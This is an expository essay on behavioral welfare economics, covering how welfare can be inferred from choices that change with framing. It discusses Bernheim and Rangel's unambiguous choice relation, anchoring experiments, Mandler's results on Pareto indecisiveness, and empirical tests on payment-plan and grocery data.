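# Which framings should count when preferences are inferred from choices, and what is lost by counting them all

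## How welfare is read from choices, and what a frame is

Behavioral welfare economics is the study of what is better or worse for people whose choices do not fit the standard model of rational choice. Economists ordinarily treat a person's choices as the evidence of what is better for that person. That evidence becomes hard to use when the way the same options are presented, called the frame, changes what the person chooses. An analyst then has to decide which frames to trust, and on what grounds.

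The order of items on a restaurant menu is an everyday example of a frame. *Nudge to nobesity II* (Dayan, 2011) reports an experiment in a small Tel Aviv café that alternated between two menus, using each on fifteen days. The menus had the same items and prices, and differed only in the order of items within three categories: coffees with alcohol, soft drinks and desserts. Waiters recorded 459 orders from one menu and 492 from the other. Among the items that changed places, about 55 percent of orders came when the item was near the top or bottom of its list and 45 percent when it was near the middle. *Food Listed First on Online Menu More Likely to Be Ordered* (Today's Dietitian, 2025) describes a larger effect in a study from Flinders University in Australia, in which women were 30 to 40 percent more likely to order healthful food when it was listed at the top of an online menu.

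The Tel Aviv waiters did not track individual customers, so their records show only a shift in what customers ordered as a group. But the natural explanation is that some customers would have ordered, for example, apple cake from one menu and cheesecake from the other. Economists call a different choice from the same options under a different frame a choice reversal.

### From choice to welfare

Under the standard rule for inferring welfare from choices, called revealed preference, if a person chooses x when y is also available, then x is better for that person than y. The rule requires some consistency in behavior. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, set out the usual condition, which is that a person who picks x from a large set still picks x after some of the other options are removed. If this condition holds, an analyst who sees a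 person choose x from the pair {x, y} can infer that the person will never pick y from any set that contains x. The analyst can then rank all the options in one list and use it to judge policies.

When a choice reverses, the first step of the rule produces a contradiction. The café customer chose apple cake when cheesecake was available, so according to the rule apple cake is better for her. She also chose cheesecake when apple cake was available, so cheesecake is better for her too. The rule doesn't take the menu into account, so it can't distinguish the two occasions.

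How an analyst should handle conflicting choices depends on why choices count. On one view, they count because they reveal underlying preferences, so the analyst should look for the true preference behind the conflict. On another view, they count simply as choices. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, takes the second view and traces it to the economist I. M. D. Little, who gave two defenses of it in 1949. The first is that people are on the whole likely to be happier the more they can have what they would choose. The second doesn't appeal to happiness and holds that it is a good thing when people can have what they would choose.

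Rubinstein and Salant doubt that even perfectly consistent choices track well-being. In one of their examples, a man receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile. He ignores the contents and takes the top file because he likes the top position, and an observer wrongly concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate. In a more extreme example, a person knows clearly what would make him happy but, through some fault in his "operating system", systematically does the opposite. An observer could detect the first problem by reversing the pile, since the man would then pick B. Changing the frame would not reveal the second problem, because the person consistently makes the same wrong choices under every frame.

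Bernheim concedes that one can contrive such counterexamples. He replies that nobody can observe well-being directly, but that if a person consistently chooses A over B, and no one can get him to choose B without misleading, confusing or coercing him, there is a strong presumption that he is better off with A. Bernheim admits that this presumption rests largely on introspection. It seems reasonable to skeptics and believers alike in ordinary life, but it is still a presumption, and the theory below relies on it.

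[Correction: the last sentence above should read "The presumption is a reasonable one in ordinary life, and the theory below inherits it."]

### Choice situations and the relation P*

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2009) reworks revealed preference theory to represent the frame explicitly. It defines a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options available to the person, given what the person knows. The frame, d, is a feature of how or when the person chooses that may change the choice but is not part of what the person receives. Bernheim and Rangel call it an ancillary condition, and their examples include the moment of choice, the prominence of a default option and exposure to an arbitrary number. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein 2008) uses nearly the same notation, developed independently.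 Its examples are the order of candidates on a ballot, an online retailer's default, and a casino table on the front page of a vacation catalogue.

The choice correspondence, C(X, d), is the set of options the person is willing to choose from X under frame d. It can contain several options if the person would accept any of them. The welfare-relevant domain, G, is the set of choice situations the analyst uses to judge what is better for the person. It may be smaller than the set of situations in which the analyst can predict behavior.

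Bernheim and Rangel then define the unambiguous choice relation, P*:

x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G in which both x and y are available.

Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, even if they sometimes choose a third option instead of x.

Suppose the café customer chooses among apple cake, cheesecake and fruit salad as follows, and the analyst admits both menus to the domain.

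| Options available | Choice from menu 1 | Choice from menu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple cake, cheesecake | Apple cake | Cheesecake |
| Apple cake, fruit salad | Apple cake | Apple cake |
| Cheesecake, fruit salad | Cheesecake | Cheesecake |
| All three | Apple cake | Cheesecake |

She never takes fruit salad when either cake is on offer, so P* ranks both cakes above it. She sometimes chooses each cake over the other, so P* leaves the cakes unranked. An option is a welfare optimum in a set if no other option in the set is unambiguously chosen over it, so apple cake and cheesecake are both welfare optima in the set of three. If her choices had been the same under both menus and had met the usual consistency conditions, P* would have been the same as ordinary revealed preference.

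A welfare optimum can be something the person never picks from the set. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever the shop stocks it with one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing is an optimum in the large set because he chooses it there. Strawberry is also an optimum, because for each alternative, including taking nothing, there is a situation where he picks strawberry over it. His choices do not show whether thirty flavors overwhelmed him or he wanted no jam.

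### What belongs to the frame and what belongs to the option

All this assumes that d is separate from the options in X. An economist could remove any reversal by including d in the description of the options. If "apple cake ordered from menu 1" and "apple cake ordered from menu 2" counted as different goods, the customer would never have contradicted herself. But each good would then exist in only one decision problem, so the analyst could learn nothing from one choice about another.

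Bernheim and Rangel therefore propose a test: a condition belongs to the frame if it changes when someone else chooses on the person's behalf, and to the option if it doesn't. Suppose a planner, meaning an official who decides for others, must give someone either a red car or a green one. Red means the same thing whoever chooses, so color belongs to the option, and the planner can sensibly ask which car the person would choose. Menu order belongs to the frame, because the person no longer reads the menu from top to bottom when a friend orders for her. Bernheim applies the same test to hunger. Hunger at the time of choosing is a frame, but hunger at the time of eating is part of what the person experiences, so a full description of the food has to allow for it.

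Salant and Rubinstein define a frame differently, as any observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway. They warn that the notation alone does not guarantee this irrelevance. For example, when a matchmaker must find a husband for a particular woman, the woman could be written down as the "frame", yet matching the same man with a different woman is plainly a different outcome. Their definition requires a prior view of what is rational, and the main attraction of the delegation test is that it requires less.

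Reading welfare from choices is unreliable when the act of choosing is itself pleasant or painful. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) pointed out that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who is choosing. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) illustrates the problem with a character called Norma, taken from earlier work by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma always splits a sum of money equally with a friend because she would feel guilty doing anything else, but she fervently wishes someone would take the decision away from her and give her the whole sum. A planner who copies her choices will split the money against her wishes. Because Norma chooses the same way every time, the planner sees no reversal that would reveal the mistake.

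The problem also arises with real people. In an online experiment, Bernheim and colleagues compared divisions of money that participants chose with divisions that a computer chose for them. They asked participants what feelings they anticipated from each outcome, and used participants' choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered. Participants were better off with any given division when the computer had picked it, and the difference was greater for less equal divisions. Standard choice-based analysis therefore overstated how much people gained from being assigned the more equal split, and could even get the direction wrong. The estimates depend on how well people report their feelings, but the result is enough to cast doubt on the delegation test wherever guilt or pride is at stake, which is less of a concern when people choose from a dessert menu.

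Bernheim and Rangel do not insist that others draw the line where they do. Their method works wherever an analyst draws it, and two analysts who reach different verdicts can at least find where they disagree.

### Why P* has no cycles

A relation that ranked a above b, b above c and c above a would be useless for judging welfare, because each option would be worse than another. P* cannot contain such a cycle, and the proof takes only a few lines.

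Suppose there were a cycle in which b is never chosen when a is available, c is never chosen when b is available, and a is never chosen when c is available. Then the person could not choose anything from the set containing a, b and c, under any frame. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that the person always chooses something, and that the domain contains every finite set of options under at least one frame. These assumptions rule out the cycle, and the same argument rules out cycles of any length.

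Their first theorem also covers weaker comparisons. An option x is weakly unambiguously chosen over y if, whenever both are available and the person is willing to choose y, she is also willing to choose x. A chain of such comparisons cannot form a cycle if even one link is a strict P* ranking. If it did, then in a choice from the set of all options in the chain, the strict link would rule out one option, each weak link would rule out the next, and again nothing would remain. So a planner who follows these rankings can never pay for an "improvement" in a series of swaps that ends where it began.

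The assumption about finite sets is needed here, as another of their examples shows. A person chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from {a, b, c}, with no frames involved. P* ranks a above b and b above c, but it does not rank a against c, because each is chosen once when both are available. So P* is not transitive. In the full set, a is still the welfare optimum. But without the choice from {a, b, c}, the person never chooses a over c, so P* ranks c above a and forms a cycle. Every option then ranks below another, and the set has no optimum.

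Salant and Rubinstein note that a relation based only on choices from pairs ranks more than P* does, but needs an extra condition to guarantee that it has no cycles. This matters in practice because experimenters often collect only pairwise choices, and observing choices from every set is demanding. The café's ten desserts form 1,013 sets of two or more. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to fill gaps in the data with the predictions of a reliable model of behavior, but the welfare ranking is then only as good as those predictions.

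### The most discerning relation that never overrules a choice

Freedom from cycles is a weak requirement, since even a relation that ranked nothing would meet it. The second theorem explains why Bernheim and Rangel choose P* in particular.

An analyst overrules a choice by declaring that a person who picked y from some set would have been better off with another option in that set. Under P* this never happens to a choice in the domain, because by definition x does not rank above y if the person ever chose y while x was available. Other relations share this property, including the one that ranks nothing. By the theorem, any other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs than P*, and all of its rankings are also in P*.

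To see why, suppose an analyst ranks x above y although P* does not. The domain must then contain some situation in which both were available and the person chose y, and the analyst must say that this choice was a mistake. Adding any ranking to those in P* therefore means overruling at least one of the person's choices. An analyst who leaves out a ranking in P* ignores a pattern that holds in all of the person's choices.

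The guarantee covers only choices inside the domain, and Bernheim and Rangel take the domain as given when they prove both theorems. In the café, an analyst who admits only menu 1 ranks apple cake above cheesecake, one who admits only menu 2 ranks them the other way, and one who admits both finds no ranking, since every added situation is another chance for an exception. All three can cite both theorems, and none overrules a choice in the domain they picked. The customer's orders alone give no reason to prefer one menu to the other. Bernheim and Rangel warn that a domain of all conceivable choice situations might leave choice "essentially useless" as a guide, and that an analyst would then have to remove some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate the person. They ask analysts to state such exclusions openly and to justify them by objective criteria where possible.

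## Prices pulled by an arbitrary number: what happens when every frame is admitted

An analyst who cannot justify excluding any frame can admit them all and accept whatever ranking is left. The more strongly choices respond to frames, the less of the ranking is left. Experiments on anchoring are a hard test because the frame is a number plainly unrelated to the value of the goods.

### Social security numbers and keyboards

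Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, ran the best-known of these experiments with 55 MBA students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They showed the students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning the prices. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. The students could end up buying one of the products, and the rules gave them no reason to misstate their maximum.

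Students with high numbers offered much more. The table compares the average maximum among the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
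| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one. Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that people respond sensibly to differences between goods, but around a base level that an irrelevant number can move. The order of the goods was more stable than the difference in price between them. The average student in the lowest fifth would pay $7.45 more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and the average student in the highest fifth would pay $29.46 more.

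To test whether the effect arose because the students didn't know the products well, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people at MIT put a price on listening to an unpleasant high-pitched sound. Everyone heard a 30-second sample first, so they knew what they were pricing. The experimenters then asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, participants named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the sound. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the gap between them did not close over the rounds.

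Competition did not close the gap either. In another experiment, 53 students in groups of six to eight bid against each other to be paid for listening to sounds. The average bid for a 60-second sound was 67 cents in the groups that had first considered 10 cents, and $2.11 in the groups that had first considered a dollar. Bids moved closer together within each group, but the difference between the two kinds of group remained.

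When 90 students ranked the sound against annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their social security numbers had no detectable effect on where they ranked it, although the same numbers had affected the payments they asked for. But an anchor can also affect choices that don't involve money. At Berkeley, 59 people chose between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those first asked about one minute of sound would tolerate 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those first asked about three minutes would tolerate 162 seconds.

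Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, settle on one when they first have to decide, and keep later decisions consistent with it. In a test, 44 students priced three different sounds after considering 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. For the last sound, students in the rising order asked for 45 cents on average, though they had just considered 90, while those in the falling order asked for 63 cents after considering 10. So the first number mattered more than the latest one. If this account is right, an observer who follows a single shopper will see orderly choices and few reversals, and can detect the arbitrariness only by comparing people who started from different numbers.

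Later experiments cast doubt on the size of the effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects on the prices of goods and none on the prices of lotteries. The research-methods blog Data Colada defends the original result, arguing that in a replication of the noise experiment the anchor's effect was smaller in cents but similar in relative terms, that the original p-values don't look like the result of selective reporting, and that the first experiment has worked repeatedly in a classroom. Anchors can probably move prices, but a threefold difference is likely not typical.

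Ariely and colleagues think the experiments undermine the idea that choices reveal true preferences, since a price that depends on a social security number can hardly reveal a true preference. Bernheim and Rangel think an analyst can still use the same behavior. A person chooses consistently under any fixed anchor, so the analyst can ask which comparisons hold under every anchor.

### Adding a frame can only remove rankings

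A single contrary choice removes a ranking from P*, so enlarging the domain can never add rankings.

To prove this, let G be a welfare-relevant domain and let G′ be a larger one that contains every choice situation in G. Suppose that P* ranks x above y on G′. Then the person never chooses y in any situation in G′ where both are available. This includes every such situation in G, so P* also ranks x above y on G.

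So adding a frame can remove rankings but cannot create or reverse them. The set of welfare optima can only stay the same or grow, because an option stops being an optimum only when P* ranks something above it. An analyst who wants more rankings from the same choices has to exclude at least one frame.

This property depends on how strict the relation is. Bernheim and Rangel also define a looser relation, which ranks x above y if the person is sometimes willing to choose x but not y, and never willing to choose y but not x. Suppose the person would choose either option under one frame, but only x under another. Adding the second frame to the first makes the looser relation rank x above y. P* still doesn't rank them, because the person was willing to choose y under the first frame. The two relations coincide if the person is willing to choose exactly one option in every situation.

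### When P* is unanimity among selves

Economists sometimes describe a person whose choices vary with the frame as a collection of "selves", one for each frame. Bernheim and Rangel prove that under two conditions P* is the same as unanimity among these selves. One condition is that the domain pairs every set of options with every frame. The other is that, under each frame d, the person's choices maximize some utility function u_d. The theorem then reads:

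x P* y if and only if u_d(x) > u_d(y) for every frame d.

Suppose first that every self gives x higher utility than y. Then y is not the best option under any frame when x is available, so the person never chooses y when x is available, and P* ranks x above y. Conversely, suppose P* ranks x above y. The domain contains the pair {x, y} under every frame, and the person never chooses y from it. Since they choose something, they choose x alone, so x has the higher utility under every frame.

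The theorem lets an analyst use the unanimity rule without believing that a person contains several decision-makers. Anchoring meets both conditions, because one can show a person any number before any choice. A person's selves at different dates, which a later section discusses, fail the first condition because nobody can choose what they consumed in the past.

A small model shows what unanimity leaves undecided. Suppose a person divides her income between firewood and everything else, and her choices maximize

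U = y + 2d√z,

where z is the number of loads of wood, y is the money she has left, and d is the pull of the anchor. For any given z she would pay up to 2d√z, so doubling d doubles her willingness to pay. Let the price be $1 a load and her income M. She then chooses z to maximize M − z + 2d√z. The derivative, −1 + d/√z, is zero when √z = d, so the best amount is z = d².

If the anchors in the domain run from 1 to 1.2, she buys between 1 and 1.44 loads. Every amount in this range is a welfare optimum, because she chooses it under some anchor. Amounts outside the range are not optima. Half a load, for example, ranks below one load under P*, because every self would rather have one load at this price. If the anchors run from 0.5 to 2, the optima stretch from 0.25 to 4 loads, so an adviser who relies on P* could recommend any amount within a sixteenfold range. These anchors change her willingness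 to pay by a factor of four, which is only a little more than the difference between the lowest and highest fifths for the keyboard.

The same ambiguity also affects money measures of welfare. Suppose the price doubles to $2 while the anchor stays at 1, so that she cuts her purchase from one load to a quarter of a load. Leaving out her income, the old bundle is worth −1 + 2d to the self with anchor d, and the new bundle with a payment of m dollars is worth −0.5 + m + d. The payment therefore makes up for the price rise if m is greater than d − 0.5. With anchors from 1 to 1.2, every self agrees that more than 70 cents is enough and that less than 50 cents is too little. With anchors from 0.5 to 2, the payment needed ranges from nothing to $1.50, so the planner can't tell whether doubling the price did her any appreciable harm.

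### How quickly the ranking empties

In the firewood example, an analyst could add any number of anchors between 0.5 and 2 without losing a ranking. Utility is linear in d, so if the selves at the two ends of that range agree about a pair of bundles, all the selves in between agree too.

Other frames may produce more disagreement. If one frame leads a person to rank ten desserts in some order and another leads to exactly the reverse order, the selves disagree about every pair, so these two frames are enough to leave P* with no rankings.

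Suppose instead that k frames each produce a ranking at random, independently of the others. For a given pair, the chance that all k frames put the first option higher is (1/2)^k, and the chance that they all put the second higher is the same. So the pair stays ranked with probability 2 × (1/2)^k, or 2^(1−k). This is one half for two frames, one sixteenth for five, and about 0.2 percent for ten.

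Real choices are not random, so a milder case is more informative. Suppose the person has an underlying ranking, and each frame independently flips any given pair 5 percent of the time. P* ranks a pair only if all k frames order it the same way. The probability that no frame flips the pair is 0.95^k, and the chance that every frame flips it is negligible for more than a few frames. P* therefore keeps about 60 percent of pairs with ten frames and only 8 percent with fifty, even though each frame alone agrees with the underlying ranking on 95 percent of pairs.

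The result of this calculation depends heavily on independence, which means that a pair that hasn't flipped under ten frames is just as likely to flip under the eleventh as any other pair. The next table keeps the 5 percent rate for each frame and changes only which pairs flip.

| Number of frames | Each frame flips different pairs | Flips are independent | All flips fall on the same 5 percent of pairs |
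|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% survive | 77% survive | At least 95% survive |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | At least 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | At least 95% |
| 50 | 0% | 8% | At least 95% |

The last column is plausible if frames mostly change choices between options the person likes almost equally. Someone who barely cares whether she has apple cake or cheesecake may follow the menu, the waiter or the lighting, but none of them will make her order something she dislikes. The other columns are more plausible if each frame draws attention to a different feature of the options, such as price, calories or appearance, and so affects a different set of comparisons. Which is closer to the truth is an empirical question, so the next section looks at how many pairs P* ranks in real data.

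### When every division of goods is Pareto optimal

Gaps in one person's ranking become more serious when a policy affects many people. Economists who don't want to weigh one person's gain against another's loss usually rely on the Pareto criterion. An allocation is a division of the available goods among people. It is Pareto optimal if no other feasible allocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. When "better off" means better under every admitted frame, fewer changes count as improvements, so more allocations are optimal.

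Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, proved that the resulting set can be very large, and that slight diversity across frames can make every allocation Pareto optimal. For example, two neighbors might share two loads of firewood, have plenty of money, and both choose as in the model above. With a single anchor of 1, a neighbor who has z loads would pay 1/√z per load for a little more. If one neighbor has more wood than the other, these values differ and both can gain from a trade. The only Pareto optimal division of the wood is therefore one load each, however the money is divided.

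If we admit anchors from 1 to 1.2, each neighbor's value for a little more wood ranges from 1/√z to 1.2/√z. A trade benefits both of them under every anchor only if their ranges don't overlap. The ranges overlap as long as neither neighbor has more than 1.44 times as much wood as the other, so every division that gives each of them between 0.82 and 1.18 loads is Pareto optimal. With anchors from 0.5 to 2, the same is true of every division that gives each of them between 0.12 and 1.88 loads.

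With one anchor, the optimal allocations form a line because only the division of money can vary, but with a range of anchors they form a band because the division of wood can vary too. Mandler's 2008 working version of the paper generalizes this increase in dimension. With I people and L goods, the Pareto set in the standard model has I − 1 dimensions, while the set of all allocations has L(I − 1). For 100 people and 10 goods, these are 99 and 990. If each person's frames disagree in enough directions, which generally takes at least as many frames as there are goods, the Pareto set has the full L(I − 1) dimensions, and almost every optimum is surrounded on all sides by other optima. Mandler uses a version of the looser relation described earlier, which makes improvements easier to find, so the large set of optima does not result from an unusually strict standard for improvement.

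A planner who follows the Pareto criterion would therefore ignore small distortions. Suppose each neighbor has one load of wood, and smoke from the first neighbor's fire costs the second c dollars per load. With one anchor, any positive c justifies moving some wood to the second neighbor in exchange for money. With anchors from 1 to 1.2, the first neighbor might need as much as $1.20 per load to be better off under every anchor, and the second is sure to gain only if the price is below 1 + c. No trade satisfies both unless the smoke costs more than 20 cents a load.

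Counting every frame can make every allocation Pareto optimal. Suppose two people have constant values for wood, $1.00 a load for the first and $1.01 for the second. Without frames, the second person should buy wood from the first until the wood or the money runs out. Now let frames move each value up or down by one cent, so that the first person's value ranges from $0.99 to $1.01 and the second's from $1.00 to $1.02. These ranges overlap however much wood each person has, so no trade helps both people under every frame.

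Pareto optimality in this sense is little reason to favor an allocation. In the firewood example, a division qualifies if some choice of anchors, one for each neighbor, makes it optimal in the ordinary sense. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) prove a related result for people whose past choices only partly reveal their preferences. An allocation is efficient according to an incomplete ranking built from the choice data exactly when it is efficient for some utility functions consistent with those data.

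### Why small anomalies may do little harm

Bernheim and Rangel had replied to an earlier, 2006 version of this criticism. They agreed that the Pareto set can have full dimension, but were not troubled by it, because the set is "almost thin" when departures from standard choice are small.

Their reply rests on a group of convergence theorems. These apply to a sequence of ever smaller anomalies, in which the person's choices approach those of someone who maximizes a single continuous utility function. The choices have to get close in every situation in the domain, including the least favorable frame. Under some further technical conditions, the sets of bundles that P* ranks above and below any given bundle then approach those of the standard theory. The upper and lower bounds on compensation for a price change approach a single figure. Any sequence of Pareto optimal allocations can converge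 only to an allocation that is Pareto optimal in the ordinary sense.

Both sides can be right, because a set of optimal divisions can be two-dimensional and still be narrow, like a strip of paper. If the firewood anchors run only from 1 to 1.01, the optimal divisions still form a band, but each neighbor's share must lie between 0.99 and 1.01 loads. A planner would still ignore a smoke cost of half a cent per load, but would act on one of 2 cents. Mandler's result shows that the Pareto criterion cannot distinguish between allocations that are close enough together, and the convergence theorems show that when anomalies are small, the allocations it cannot distinguish are close together.

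In the example with constant values, a one-cent framing effect made every allocation optimal because the two people's values differed by only one cent. If the effect shrinks below half a cent, the ranges separate and the ordinary result returns. So for a fixed group of people, small enough anomalies do little harm, as Bernheim and Rangel claim. But for an anomaly of any given size, however small, there are groups of people for whom it makes every allocation optimal. A policymaker therefore can't tell in advance from the theorems how small an anomaly must be to do little harm.

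They also help little when anomalies are large. If anchors triple what people will pay, the limiting case is a poor guide, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that the relation may be extremely coarse when choices conflict severely. If the weaker effects in later experiments are closer to the truth, Bernheim and Rangel's position looks much better.

The same weakness makes another of Bernheim and Rangel's results less impressive. They show that if all choices count, firms maximize profit and there are no ordinary market failures, a competitive market leads to a Pareto optimal outcome, with almost no restriction on how consumers behave. Each consumer picked her bundle from everything she could afford, so any bundle that P* ranks above it must cost more than she had to spend. An alternative better for everyone in this sense would therefore cost more than the whole economy could pay. The proof is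 valid, but it applies equally to a market where every buyer has just looked at a high social security number. Ariely and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that markets which give consumers what they choose need not maximize their welfare. Bernheim and Rangel allow for this, but only if the analyst excludes some choices.

### Comparing people when their rankings are incomplete

Mandler (2020) later proposed a way to reach definite recommendations without excluding frames. *Distributive Justice for Behavioural Welfare Economics* replaces the Pareto criterion with a form of utilitarianism, which judges allocations by the sum of people's utilities. Ordinary utilitarianism needs a complete utility function for each person, which people whose choices depend on the frame don't have. Mandler therefore divides goods into groups, such as food and fuel. Each person has a definite utility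 for the goods in each group, but the weight they give one group against another varies with the frame.

The planner then judges how much different people benefit from goods within the same group, but doesn't have to decide how much fuel is worth in terms of food. Suppose two people each get √w from w loads of wood and √f from f baskets of food, and the planner counts their satisfactions equally. Their total satisfaction from wood is greatest when they share the wood equally, and the same is true of food. This holds whatever weight anyone puts on wood relative to food, so there is one best allocation. Mandler proves the result for any number of people and groups, provided each group's utility has diminishing returns and depends only on the goods in that group. If the usefulness of fuel depends on how much food a person has, there can be several optima, but Mandler shows that the set of optima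 has dimension at most the number of goods minus one.

This precision requires the comparisons between people that the Pareto criterion was designed to avoid. It can also conflict with what people want. Suppose one person gives wood twice the weight of food under every frame, and the other does the reverse. At the equal division, both would gladly trade, which would be a Pareto improvement. Mandler shows that such conflicts disappear when people's weights vary enough across frames, again provided that each group's utility depends only on its own goods. The planner's weights are then among those that each person uses under some frame. So the more inconsistent people are, the less often the planner has to override them, because there are fewer trades that they prefer under every frame.

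Other ways of completing the ranking also require a judgment that the choices don't supply. *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) treats disagreement across frames as the planner's uncertainty about a person's true preferences, and applies theories of decision under uncertainty. The planner must then assume that a true preference exists and decide how cautious to be.

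Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show how much such a decision can matter. They asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations, and 26 percent said they could not make some of these comparisons. The gaps came from "don't know" answers rather than changing frames, but they are of the same kind. Each person's well-being, expressed as an income, could be located only within an interval. Of the people in the worst-off tenth by the lower end of their interval, only 42 percent were still there by the upper end. Burone and Decancq argue that choosing either end, or a point in between, is not neutral.

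Mandler says explicitly that the utilitarian method is for distributing goods among people. It doesn't help with decisions that people cannot settle for themselves, such as how much to consume now and how much to invest for the future. It also doesn't help the person buying firewood at $1 a load, since there is nobody else to compare her with. If the analyst admits anchors from 0.5 to 2, the buyer's welfare optima still range from a quarter of a load to four loads.

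## Payment plans and grocery baskets: how much of the ranking survives in data

Several theorists expected P* to rank too few options to be useful. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, called it "typically a coarse binary relation" that becomes coarser as an analyst records more behavior. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, raised the same objection. Both pairs would instead model the mental process that makes a person's choices inconsistent, and use the model to infer the preferences behind them.

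In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a voter ranks three parties as Left, Center, Right on one occasion and as Center, Right, Left on another. Only Center and Right appear in the same order both times, so P* ranks one pair out of three. Now suppose the voter makes only small errors, which can swap neighbors in her true ranking but can't put her least favorite party above her favorite. Her favorite must then be above her least favorite in both reports. Only Center and Right fit, so her true ranking is Center, Left, Right. The assumption about errors settles the two pairs that P* leaves open, but the ranking may be wrong if that assumption is false.

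### Choices between payment plans

Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how much P* ranks in two existing data sets. The first comes from an experiment that Manzini and Mariotti ran with Italian university students, 102 of whom chose between payment plans for real money. Every plan paid €48 in total. For example, one paid €24, €16 and €8 after three, six and nine months, and another paid €8, €8 and €32. The plans were split into two groups of four, and each student chose once from every set of two or more plans within each group, making 22 choices in all.

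Fifty-four students (53 percent) made choices that contained at least one cycle. The shortest kind of cycle is a direct contradiction, in which a student chooses x when y is available and y when x is available. For these 54 students, P* ranked an average of 9.6 of the 12 pairs of plans, or 80 percent. It left only one pair unranked for about half of them, and at least half of the pairs unranked for 9 percent.

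Random choices would have let P* rank far fewer pairs. Any two plans x and y appear together in one set of two, two sets of three and one set of four. A student who chooses at random avoids y in all four sets with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is one sixth. She avoids x with the same probability, so on average P* ranks only a third of the pairs. Bouacida and Martin simulated a million random choosers and found that P* ranked half of the pairs or fewer for 94 percent of them. The students' choices were therefore much more orderly than the number of cycles suggests. An earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* reports that the guidance from P* was consistent with a dislike of delay, which would put the plans that pay more money early at the top.

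### Ten years of groceries

The second data set comes from the market research company Nielsen, which has households scan their groceries at home. Bouacida and Martin used the records of 1,193 people who lived alone and bought food every month from 2004 to 2013. They added up each month's purchases in six categories, such as dairy products and frozen food. Each person has 120 monthly baskets, which form 7,140 pairs. If June's basket would have cost no more than May's at May's prices, a person who bought May's basket chose it over June's.

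All 1,193 people had cycles in their choices, but P* still ranked an average of 7,082 pairs per person, or 99.2 percent. The average person contradicted herself directly on only 29 pairs. Roughly another 29 were unranked because, each time she bought one basket, she could not have afforded the other. The original definition of P* would rank each of those baskets above the other, since she never chose either when the other was available. Bouacida and Martin avoid this by also requiring that she chose x at least once when y was available before ranking x above y. Under their definition, extra observations can add rankings where data were missing, as well as remove existing rankings.

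Bouacida and Martin also simulated shoppers who spent the same amount each month as the real ones but divided it among the six categories at random. P* ranked 97.9 percent of pairs for them, nearly as many as the 99.2 percent for the real shoppers, probably because spending varied from month to month. Someone who spent $300 in May and $150 in June could probably have afforded June's basket in May, but not May's basket in June. P* then ranks May's basket higher whatever was in it. Much of the grocery ranking may therefore show only that people chose larger baskets when they spent more.

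### How many options remain

How much guidance an adviser gets depends on which pairs are unranked as well as how many. The café customer has only one unranked pair, but it is her top two desserts, so she has two optima. If it had been her bottom two, she would have had one.

Among the students, the gaps tended to involve plans that ranked above more plans than they ranked below. This partly results from how P* works. A student who dislikes two plans will rarely choose either unless they are the only two on offer, so she has few chances to contradict herself about them.

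Even so, P* usually narrowed the options to one or two. The students chose from about 2.5 plans on average, of which P* left 1.32 as optimal. In the grocery data, it left an average of 1.31 baskets from sets that often contained dozens.

Bouacida and Martin summarize these results with an index devised by the economist Reinhard Selten:

m = r − a,

where r is the share of choices that a theory predicts correctly and a is the average share of the available options that it allows. A relation that ranks nothing is always right but allows every option, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. P* never overrules a choice in its domain, so r is always 1 for the choices used to build it, and the score depends only on how many options it excludes.

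The highest possible score is below 1 because even a perfect prediction allows one option, which is half of a set of two and a quarter of a set of four. Each group of plans had six sets of two, four of three and one of four, so the maximum was (6 × 1/2 + 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 3/4) / 11, or 0.58. For students with cycles, P* scored 0.46, compared with 0.22 for random choices. In the grocery data it scored 0.95 out of 0.96, but random purchases scored 0.94. The payment plans are therefore a much better test of whether people's choices are orderly enough for P* to be useful.

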